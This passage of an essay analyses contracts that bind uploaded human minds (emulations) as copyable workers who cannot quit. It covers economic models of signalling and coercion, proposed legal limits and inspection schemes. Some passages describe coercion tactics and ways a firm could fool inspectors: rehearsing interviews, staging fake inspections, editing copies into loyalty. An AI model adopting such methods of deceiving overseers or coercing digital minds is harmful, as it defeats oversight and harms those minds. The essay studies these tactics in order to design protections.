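Now suppose that they are emulations, that copying is free and that running each one costs 80 dollars a day. The 99 can cut their price only to 80 dollars. Copies of the other template produce 2 dollars more, so their owner can win the jobs at any price below 82 dollars. Her copies fill all 100 jobs, and she makes nearly 2 dollars a day on each. If a second person waives the right, competition between the two templates lowers the price to 80 dollars. The remaining 98 people could match that offer only by working for 78 dollars, which would not pay for their hardware.

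The right to quit is safer if workers earn more than they need. If every emulation could insist on at least 88 dollars and the usual wage were 90, those who wanted the right could accept 88 and stay competitive. If the wage were 80 dollars, they would have no pay to spare in exchange for the right.

So far, the waiver has not affected how well anyone works. Suppose instead that being unable to leave makes a worker less careful and less inventive, and cuts her output by 3%. She is worth 97 dollars, one dollar less than a worker who can quit, so no employer will copy her.

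| Effect of the waiver on motivation | Value of a worker who can quit | Value of a worker who cannot | Humans who cannot quit | Copies who cannot quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 dollars | 100 dollars | 1 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Cuts output by 3% | 98 dollars | 97 dollars | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The loss of motivation has little effect among humans, but among copies either all workers can quit or none can, depending on whether the loss exceeds 2%.

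Real jobs are less uniform. If bound workers lost 3% of their output in 70 of the 100 jobs and nothing in the other 30, copies of one person would fill those 30. Most workers would still be free, but that person would fill 30 times as many jobs as they could in a human workforce.

### How much motivation is worth

In 2016 the economists Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson disagreed about whether most emulations would be slaves. In a post on Econlib, Caplan predicted that a large majority would in effect be slaves. He thinks most humans would not see emulations as human, so the law would not protect them. Humans would also decide at first which brains to copy, and could choose docile ones.

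Caplan thinks this leaves employers with only one selfish reason to treat workers well, which is that they do not know how much each worker can do. A slave who is already working as hard as he can looks much like one who is holding back. But an employer could make a few dozen copies of an emulation, give them life-or-death incentives and see what they achieved. He could then threaten every other copy with horrible pain if it did worse. Caplan doubts emulations would be conscious, so he regards this as a great outcome for humans, but if he is wrong about consciousness, his forecast describes a catastrophe.

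Caplan was responding to Hanson's *The Future of Slavery*, which disputes an earlier version of Caplan's forecast. Hanson accepts that copies of one productive slave could fill a whole sector, so the number of people willing or unlucky enough to become slaves matters little compared with which jobs slaves would do more efficiently. He expects there to be some such jobs, but he thinks most jobs in an economy of emulations would be complex and would depend on motivation, which slavery damages. A debt should usually be enough for an employer to recover money spent on a worker. Hanson also notes that hunger sometimes drove humans into bondage, but poverty need not do the same to emulations, because an emulation who cannot afford to run at full speed can run more slowly and stay free.

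He also doubts that buyers would want docility. Price records from the American South show that slave buyers paid more for artisan skills and for a guarantee that a slave was healthy and unlikely to run away, but he found no data on docility. In personality research, passivity correlates most strongly with neuroticism, which tends to make people less productive.

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011) gives Hanson some support. In its model, coercion is more viable in industries where workers do not have to invest in a particular working relationship, for example by learning one employer's methods. A firm might not notice for months that an engineer has learned its systems badly, whereas an overseer can weigh a sack of cotton the same evening. However, a firm that can copy its workers needs only one of them to learn willingly. It could pay a free emulation well for a year of training and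 then copy her, if she or her contract allowed it.

In the same model, scarcer labour increases coercion only if it raises the price of what workers produce by more than it improves their alternatives. Cheap copying would lower that price, making coercion less profitable, but it would also worsen workers' alternatives, making coercion harder to escape. Cheap labour would therefore not settle the dispute by itself. The model also implies that slaves are worse off when their owners can trade them, as Ana's contract allows.

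Hanson is probably right about the average worker, but a firm that can copy minds can be more selective. Even if 99 people in 100 become sullen when they cannot leave, the firm can copy the one who does not. This is the strongest part of Caplan's case, and it does not depend on threats.

But someone who works just as well when she cannot leave probably seldom wants to leave. Her right to quit would cost an employer much less than 2%, so he would gain very little by removing it. Competition therefore seems more likely to spread compliant people than contracts that bind them. A firm might still want the contract if it planned to sell her, edit her or give her work she would hate.

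### When keeping a right looks suspicious

People may also waive a right they would like to keep, because keeping it makes them look like bad workers. Aghion and Hermalin's *Legal Restrictions on Private Contracts Can Enhance Efficiency* (1990) describes an entrepreneur who knows whether her project is likely to fail and an investor who does not. The entrepreneur can show confidence by promising a large payment if the project fails, even pledging her house, because someone with a bad project would be more likely to have to pay. She might prefer to keep her house out of the deal and be treated as an average risk, but the investor would then assume that her project was bad. If the law stops everyone from pledging their house, the investor can no longer infer anything about her project from the fact that she hasn't pledged hers.

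An invented example applies this to the right to quit. Of 100 workers, 80 are steady and worth 110,000 dollars a year to an employer, while 20 are restless and worth 90,000. Employers cannot tell them apart, so competition makes them pay everyone the average of 106,000 dollars. For a steady worker, giving up the right to quit for a year is as bad as losing 3,000 dollars, and for a restless one it is as bad as losing 10,000.

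1. A steady worker offers to waive the right. If this convinces an employer that she is steady, he pays her 110,000 dollars, and she is 1,000 dollars better off after allowing for the lost right.
2. A restless worker would not make the same offer at this point. Even if it fooled the employer, she would end up with the equivalent of 100,000 dollars instead of 106,000. Employers can therefore trust the signal.
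3. The other steady workers waive the right too. Anyone who still keeps it now looks restless, and employers offer her only 90,000 dollars.
4. The restless workers therefore waive it as well. Since everyone has done so, the waiver reveals nothing, and pay returns to 106,000 dollars.

The steady workers now have the equivalent of 103,000 dollars and the restless ones 96,000. No worker can refuse the waiver alone, because an employer would assume she was restless. A ban on the waiver would give all of them 106,000 dollars and cost employers nothing.

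The ban works only if workers cannot waive it, since the steady ones would do so at once. Aghion and Hermalin make this point about laws that protect debtors, and mention the prohibition of debt slavery as an extreme example. They also apply their model to maternity leave. A woman who does not expect to have children may ask for a contract without maternity leave so that she looks like a better hire, and others may then imitate her.

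Their result holds only if the worker knows something the employer does not and has some bargaining power. If the employer has all the bargaining power and proposes the terms, a ban cannot increase the total gain in their model. A ban can also do harm if restless workers would never imitate steady ones, because it then stops steady workers from showing that they are steady and helps nobody enough to make up for that loss.

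Emulations might not be able to keep this kind of secret. A firm could run ten test copies of an applicant and count how many asked to leave. The firm would then not need signals, but the applicant might be unable to refuse the test. *Unraveling Privacy*, a 2011 article by the legal scholar Scott Peppet, describes a similar problem. People with clean medical records or high credit scores gain by disclosing them, and others then have to disclose theirs because silence looks bad.

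Suppose five emulations differ in how likely they are to leave, and the risk of their leaving costs a firm 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 dollars a month respectively. A firm that cannot tell them apart deducts the average, 20 dollars, from everyone's pay. The two who would cost it 0 and 10 dollars agree to the test, which raises the average among the others to 30. The emulation who would cost 20 dollars now gains by agreeing, and the average for the last two becomes 35. The one who would cost 30 dollars agrees next. The last emulation can still refuse, but the firm can infer from her refusal what the test would have shown.

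All five decided for themselves, and four gained by agreeing when they did. But the firm did not ask the test copies whether they wanted to spend months under observation to determine someone else's pay.

### Contracts that harm nobody one at a time

Signalling explains how waivers can hurt the people who sign them, but the economist Kaushik Basu is more concerned with people who refuse to sign. In *The Economics and Law of Sexual Harassment in the Workplace* (2003), he imagines a firm widely known to harass its staff. Anyone who takes a job there presumably expects to benefit, so it is not obvious why a government should interfere. In *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market* (2007), he names voluntary slavery as another hard case and looks for a reason to ban some voluntary contracts without overruling anyone's judgement about their own interests.

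Basu answers that a single contract may harm no outsider even though a large number of such contracts does. He uses coffee to explain how this is possible. Most people cannot tell a cup with one grain of sugar from a cup with two, or two from three, but they can easily tell a cup with no sugar from one with thousands of grains.

His smallest example has three workers. Each prefers to sign, whatever the others do, and none notices any difference when one other person signs. But all three would rather nobody signed than everybody did. If a government allows every contract that benefits the signer and leaves the others indifferent, the workers sign one after another until they all wish nobody had signed.

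Basu applies this to "yellow-dog" contracts, in which American workers promised not to join a union. Congress acted against them in 1932. One worker who makes this promise to get a job may harm nobody. But if such contracts are legal, many firms will offer them, and jobs without the clause may become so much worse that workers who care strongly about unions are harmed. A ban therefore protects those who would refuse to sign, and justifying it doesn't require claiming that the signers were foolish. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Pollock* that bound workers drag down conditions for free ones. Basu admits that he has shown only that this effect is logically possible, and that someone would still have to build a realistic model of the labour market.

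Copying makes the harm much easier to see. In the example of the 100 templates, one person's waiver put 99 others out of work. But a more talented engineer would also have taken their jobs, and few people would ban her. The objection has to be that workers are competing by giving up a protection that nearly all of them would prefer everyone to keep. That seems true of the right to quit, but this objection would not justify banning people from working longer hours just because their competitors wanted shorter ones.

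### Bondage as the best offer left

Genicot (2001) argues in *Bonded Labor and Serfdom* that the availability of bondage can also remove a worker's better options. The peasants in her model own nothing and earn wages only at harvest, so they have to borrow for the rest of the year. If they fail to repay a local bank, it can only refuse to lend to them again. A landlord has better security, because bonded labourers have to work for him at harvest and he can deduct the debt from their wages.

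Suppose a peasant could save 50 dollars now by defaulting on a bank loan, but would lose future credit worth 80 dollars to him. He would repay, so the bank lends to him. Then a landlord offers bondage to anyone who wants it, on terms worth 40 dollars more to the peasant than having no credit at all. Defaulting would then cost the peasant only 40 dollars, because he could turn to the landlord, so he would default. The bank foresees this and stops lending. The peasant chooses bondage because it is the best offer left, but he has lost an arrangement worth twice as much to him.

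In Genicot's model, a ban on bonded labour can help the peasant by making the bank willing to lend to him. Asking him only whether he would rather be bonded or have no credit would miss this effect and make a ban look cruel. The result depends on the landlord having some monopoly power while lenders compete or limit their interest rates, and Genicot does not say that a ban always helps. If the bank would not have lent in any case, the ban leaves the peasant without credit. She notes that many freed labourers returned to their masters when governments failed to enforce a ban strictly.

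A copy who wants to leave her firm may also need credit, but someone who rents her a computer can switch it off if she stops paying, so he does not have to rely on her fear of losing future loans. This part of Genicot's argument is therefore weaker for emulations. Basu describes a threat that may be more relevant. A landlord can tell the village merchant that he will stop trading with him if the merchant deals with a certain labourer. Both men have a right to choose their customers, but the labourer may have to accept the landlord's terms even if they leave him worse off than if the landlord did not exist. A large employer of emulations could make the same threat to companies that rent out hardware.

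Müller and Schmitz (2020), in *The Right to Quit Work*, explain how making the right to quit unwaivable can raise or lower the total gain from a contract. In their example, a firm hires someone to develop a vaccine and then produce an agreed number of doses. The firm cannot see how hard he works on the research, and he has no money, so it cannot fine him if the vaccine turns out to be difficult to handle. If he can waive his right to quit, the contract may punish failure by making him produce more doses than are worth the effort. If he cannot waive it, he would quit rather than accept that punishment, so the firm has to motivate him with a bonus and may decide that his best effort is not worth paying for.

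They add a case in which the ban hurts the worker too. If the firm must buy expensive equipment first, the ban may reduce its expected profit so much that it never starts the project. For emulations, the scan could be such an expense, but copying spreads the cost over many workers. A copy who earns the firm 20 dollars a day repays her share of Ana's fee in 50 days. If a right to quit reduced her earnings to 18 dollars a day, she would take about 56 days. Those six extra days would stop the project only if the firm was already very close to turning it down.

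### What would tip the balance

Five things seem most likely to decide how far such contracts would spread.

An uploaded mind may cost little to copy but more to retrain for a different job. If an uploaded engineer who has waived the right to quit needs three months of training to become a bookkeeper, bookkeepers who keep that right may still be cheaper. The cost of training would protect their jobs only until the firm had trained one copy and saved the result. A fee for each copy would protect them for longer if it was larger than the firm's saving from the waiver.

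Enslaved emulations may be difficult and expensive to monitor. In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey points out that if a human owner checked on fast emulations once a day, ordinary workers would experience three or four years between checks, and top managers perhaps millennia. The owner could use emulations as overseers, but would then have to motivate the overseers. The available savings may also be tiny. According to a comment on Hanson's post, if an emulation earned only 0.1% more than it cost to run, monitoring that cost another 0.1% would use up the whole surplus. The same comment describes a cheaper but nastier method, in which the owner punishes one emulation severely, copies it, and only pretends that the punishments will continue. Every copy would be afraid because it would remember the original punishment.

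Resentment may take months to weaken someone's motivation to work, so it matters most for copies who run for a long time. A copy who runs for an hour may finish before she resents anything, but she also has little time to quit, so the firm gains less from her waiving the right to do so.

*Buyers' preferences.* If bound labour makes a product 2% cheaper, the product will still lose any customer who would pay 3% more for free labour. The smaller the saving, the weaker a preference for free labour can be and still outweigh it. But buyers can act on that preference only if they know who did the work, and a set of bridge calculations looks the same whoever checked it. Customers who do not care would still buy the cheaper product, and copies of one bound person could supply them all.

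If people control their own templates, a firm needs only one person's agreement to start making copies. Suppose Ana refuses to sign unless her copies can leave. The firm can ask the next engineer on its list, so the main effect of her refusal is that the bound copies are of someone else. If firms own the templates outright, they don't need anyone's agreement. A single stolen template would have the same effect as a single willing signer, wherever the thief could find customers.

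Countries might compete as firms do. Shulman thinks that an economy of emulations could double within weeks, so that a country with a productivity advantage would soon dominate the others. Other countries might drop their regulations to keep up. Even the 2% in the earlier example could matter at that speed. If two economies started out equal, and the one that allowed the waiver doubled every two weeks while the other grew 2% more slowly, the first would be about 40% larger after a year. But if losing the right to quit cut workers' output by 3%, the country that banned the waiver would pull ahead.

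## What rules could contain such contracts?

A country could ban contracts like Ana's, tax them or attach conditions to them. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) describes three ways to protect something a person is entitled to. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it has to buy it at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, others may take it if they pay a price the state sets, as when a government takes land for a road. Under an inalienability rule, nobody may buy it, even from a willing seller.

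### Why some things are not for sale

One reason to forbid a sale is that it harms outsiders. If a landowner sells to a polluter, his neighbours suffer. They could pay him not to sell, but each would wait for the others to pay. The state could instead tax the sale by the amount of the harm, or ban it if the tax would be too high for anyone to pay.

A tax might protect other workers from competition with bound copies. If giving up the right to quit makes a copy worth 2 dollars a day more, a tax of 3 dollars a day would remove the gain. But a firm that wanted to edit or sell the copy might still be willing to pay the tax, and the copy would stay bound.

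Calabresi and Melamed also use self-enslavement to illustrate "moralisms", their term for harms that nobody can price, such as the distress of people who hate to see slaves. This distress is a poor basis for protecting emulations, because a firm could prevent it by keeping its copies secret. Paternalism explains little here either, because it protects the seller, and Ana is paid and stays free.

They warn that a ban can also be a hidden way to enrich someone. Human engineers would gain from a ban on copying engineers, whether or not it helped the copies. If the engineers' union campaigned for such a ban, citing concern for the copies, legislators could ask whether the union would help pay to keep the existing copies running.

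Other restrictions apply only to some kinds of transfer. The economist Susan Rose-Ackerman pointed out in 1985 that people may donate a kidney but not sell it, while an insolvent firm may sell its assets but not give them away. Such rules can correct a market failure. Porat and Sugarman note in *Limited Inalienability Rules* (2019) that American hospitals do not use blood from paid donors because patients fear it is more likely to carry viruses. A rule that let templates give away their copies but not sell them might likewise discourage people who would sign anything for money because they do not care what happens to their copies. It would not discourage fanatics, and it would not make the copies they gave away any freer.

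In *Market-Inalienability*, Radin (1987) objects to pricing people at all. Money can replace some possessions without loss to their owner, but she thinks a person's body, convictions and character are part of who that person is. She also worries that a market in some people changes how everyone sees themselves. If some parents could sell their babies, others would find it hard not to think about what their own children were worth.

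A market in templates could have a similar effect. Once a firm had paid Ana 1,000 dollars per copy, an employer could cite that price to any engineer who asked for a raise. Radin accepts that such effects are not inevitable, since people can love a house that has a market price. But copies of Ana, unlike a house, could compete with her for work.

Radin is more permissive about prostitution. She would let women sell sex but forbid pimping and recruitment, a compromise she calls incomplete commodification. One reason she treats babies differently is that they do not choose to be sold. By the same reasoning, a copy may sell her own labour, but Ana may not sell the copy, and nobody may broker templates.

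### A sale that the seller can always undo

Porat and Sugarman propose a compromise between allowing and forbidding a sale. The seller may make the deal, but she can cancel it without penalty if she returns what she received, and she cannot waive this right. They count a job as an example if the worker can quit at any time and cannot sign that freedom away. American copyright law has a slower version, which lets an author take back rights 35 years after transferring them.

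They expect buyers to respond by explaining the deal better, choosing sellers who know what they want, and perhaps paying more so that sellers don't cancel. But a buyer can lose an investment through no fault of their own.

This rule would need two changes to work for Ana's copies. Each copy must hold the right to cancel, because Ana would have to give up a million dollars to use it. A copy must also be able to cancel without refunding the money, since she received none of it. Copying also makes one of the benefits less attractive, because a firm that searches carefully for someone who will not cancel may find one very compliant person and start 1,000 copies of her.

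### Seven rules compared

| Rule | What it prevents | Cost to willing workers | How a firm might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal ban on owning emulations | Buying and selling people | They cannot raise money by selling themselves | Call the copy licensed software |
| Contract voidable at any time | Holding a copy who objects | Fewer offers from firms that fear losing their investment | Delete copies who object and restart them |
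| Fixed term | Bondage for life | They have to sign again | Start a new copy when the term ends |
| Exit with somewhere to run | Holding a copy by controlling her hardware | Part of the cost of the hardware | Say she is too dangerous to release |
| Limits on editing | Engineered consent | Delays to edits they want | Select compliant people instead |
| Minimum standard of life | Misery, and perhaps deletion | Fewer jobs for copies | Run her comfortably but extremely slowly |
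| Whoever starts a copy pays for her upkeep | Abandoned copies | Fewer jobs for copies | Use a shell company that goes bankrupt |

A ban on ownership would have to cover an owner's powers, not only the legal title. Otherwise a firm could claim to own only a computer and a file, and go on editing and deleting the uploaded minds running on it.

The length of a fixed term depends on whose time the law counts. If a firm ran a copy at 1,000 times human speed, a five-year term by the calendar would last 5,000 years for her. If the law counted only the time she experienced, the firm could pause her for a century and still be entitled to the rest of the term. The term should therefore end once five years have passed either by the calendar or for her, whichever comes first.

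A right to exit could be fairly cheap. At 80 dollars a day, giving a departing copy 30 days at human speed to look for work costs 2,400 dollars. If one copy in ten leaves each year, the average cost is about 66 cents a day per copy, while each copy earns the firm 20 dollars a day. The firm would need insurance in case all 1,000 copies left at once.

Safety is a harder problem. Some emulations might really be dangerous, but a firm could also claim that an emulation is dangerous as an excuse to keep a valuable worker. An independent body would have to decide whether the claim is true, and it could move a dangerous copy to a secure computer that the firm does not own.

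Bradley and Saad would rather delay creating such minds until people have resolved the ethical problems. Delay would protect copies better than any rule in the table, but they concede that avoiding such minds altogether may be unrealistic.

### Who may start a copy, and who pays?

Parents usually care about their children, but firms and governments may not care about the digital minds they create. Bostrom and Shulman therefore want to regulate reproduction, so that nobody creates minds whose lives would not be good enough. They point out that unlimited copying would also quickly bankrupt a universal basic income and let people manufacture voters. They suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to discourage their production. This would punish the copies for their maker's crime and leave them less able to protect themselves.

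They also propose something like child protective services for digital minds. They suggest saving the final state of each of today's most advanced AI systems and spending perhaps 0.1% of the budget on storage. At that rate, storage for a copy who costs 80 dollars a day to run would cost 8 cents a day.

In 2023, Bostrom and Shulman thought it premature to call for government regulation. They also preferred international rules, because a careful country or company that acted alone might fall behind. The case for waiting is weaker for rules about scans, because a firm could store a scan for decades until it found a lenient government. People therefore need protection before anyone scans them.

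A participant in *Superintelligence 18* suggests that people should be free to copy themselves if they support every copy. But unless the law also set a minimum speed, they could meet this requirement by paying the 584 dollars that a slow retirement would cost for each copy.

The same discussion combines this with treating a person and all their copies as one legal unit, or "citizen unit", with one vote and one basic income. A protective service would move abused copies to other units, and a yearly quota, based on economic growth, would limit how many copies could become independent. Copies over the quota would have to stay in a unit, or wait while running very slowly or not at all, so an abused copy might have to wait for the economy to grow. Another participant objects that if a unit may kill its members, the law can hardly stop it from threatening them.

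### The bargain that a ban takes away

Libertarians object that a ban on self-sale removes the only deal some people can get, as in Block's example of the father with a dying child. An emulation might face a similar choice if she had run out of money and nobody would hire her unless she gave up the right to leave. Radin calls this kind of problem a "double bind". Allowing the sale may degrade the seller, but banning it may leave her in a position she thinks is worse.

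The usual argument for restricting these contracts is that an uploaded person who accepts one harms other workers, especially if a firm can copy her. But a restriction would also require her to give up her best offer for their benefit, so they would owe her something in return.

Radin argues that if neither allowing nor banning the sale respects people, society should consider redistributing wealth and power. With a modest payment of 584 dollars for each emulation who would otherwise stop running, none would have to choose between bondage and ceasing to run. An emulation who found slow retirement dull could still take a job that she was free to leave. Some employers would not hire her on those terms, so the ban would still harm her, but much less than it harms the father.

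### What would survive of Ana's contract?

Most of these rules would leave Ana's copies in a bad position if a country adopted only one of them.

- A narrow ban on ownership strikes out the clauses on owning and selling copies. The firm can still edit and delete them, and it keeps the clause against withdrawal as a term of its software licence.
- If the contract is voidable, the clause against withdrawal goes, and so does the firm's right to keep a copy who objects. Every other clause survives until she objects.
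- A fixed term supplies an end date and changes nothing else.
- A right to exit with hardware also removes the clause against withdrawal, and stops the firm from deleting a copy who asks to leave. It can still sell or edit her before she asks.
- Limits on editing remove only the editing clause.
- A minimum standard and a duty of upkeep could end the right to delete, but the firm could still own a comfortable copy for ever.

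If a country adopted all seven rules, Ana would keep her fee, and the firm could keep the scan and start up to 1,000 copies, but it would have to offer each copy a job she could refuse. Setting aside $2,400 per copy for a job search and $584 for slow retirement would cost about $3 million for 1,000 copies. The copies would earn the firm that much in 150 days if it paid only their running costs, and it would take longer if it also paid them wages.

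### How could an inspector ask a copy whether she wants to leave?

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that their imagined digital inspector could have public source code, so that everyone could check what it does. But they warn that cryptography may make some things easier to hide. Even an inspector with full access might find it hard to tell whether a copy who is quietly checking bridge calculations is content or afraid to complain.

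If the inspector questions Ana on the firm's computer, the firm can alter her answer. It can also rehearse the interview with 100 copies and present the one who sounds happiest, or stage fake inspections and delete any copy who complains. If 99 inspections in 100 are fake, it is sensible for her to say she is happy. Ana could agree on a password with the inspectors before her scan, but all her copies would know it, so the firm could learn it by tricking or torturing just one of them.

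Inspectors would do better to move a copy out of the firm before asking whether she wants to be there. They could choose copies at random from a public register, run them on public hardware and make the firm give up its own versions. Each copy would stay for a week, whatever she said at first, and would go back only if she asked to. Faking a ten-minute interview costs the firm about 56 cents in running time, and faking a whole week costs 560 dollars. If inspectors chose one copy in 50 each year, the real weeks would cost about 11 dollars a year for each copy on the register. If many of those chosen refused to go back, the inspectors could move the rest.

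If the firm had edited a copy to be loyal, she would still ask to go back, so inspectors also need a way to detect edits. The rules could require the firm to send the register a digital fingerprint of each copy's state whenever it paused or restarted her. Her state should not change during a pause, so if the two fingerprints differ, somebody has edited her.

An edit made while she is running is harder to find. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an AI system's operator should keep enough information to reconstruct its final state exactly if saving the whole state is too expensive. With such a record, an inspector could replay an hour of a copy's life and check whether she ended up in the same state. But on their view she would experience the hour again, so if the firm had tortured her during it, the inspector would be torturing her a second time.
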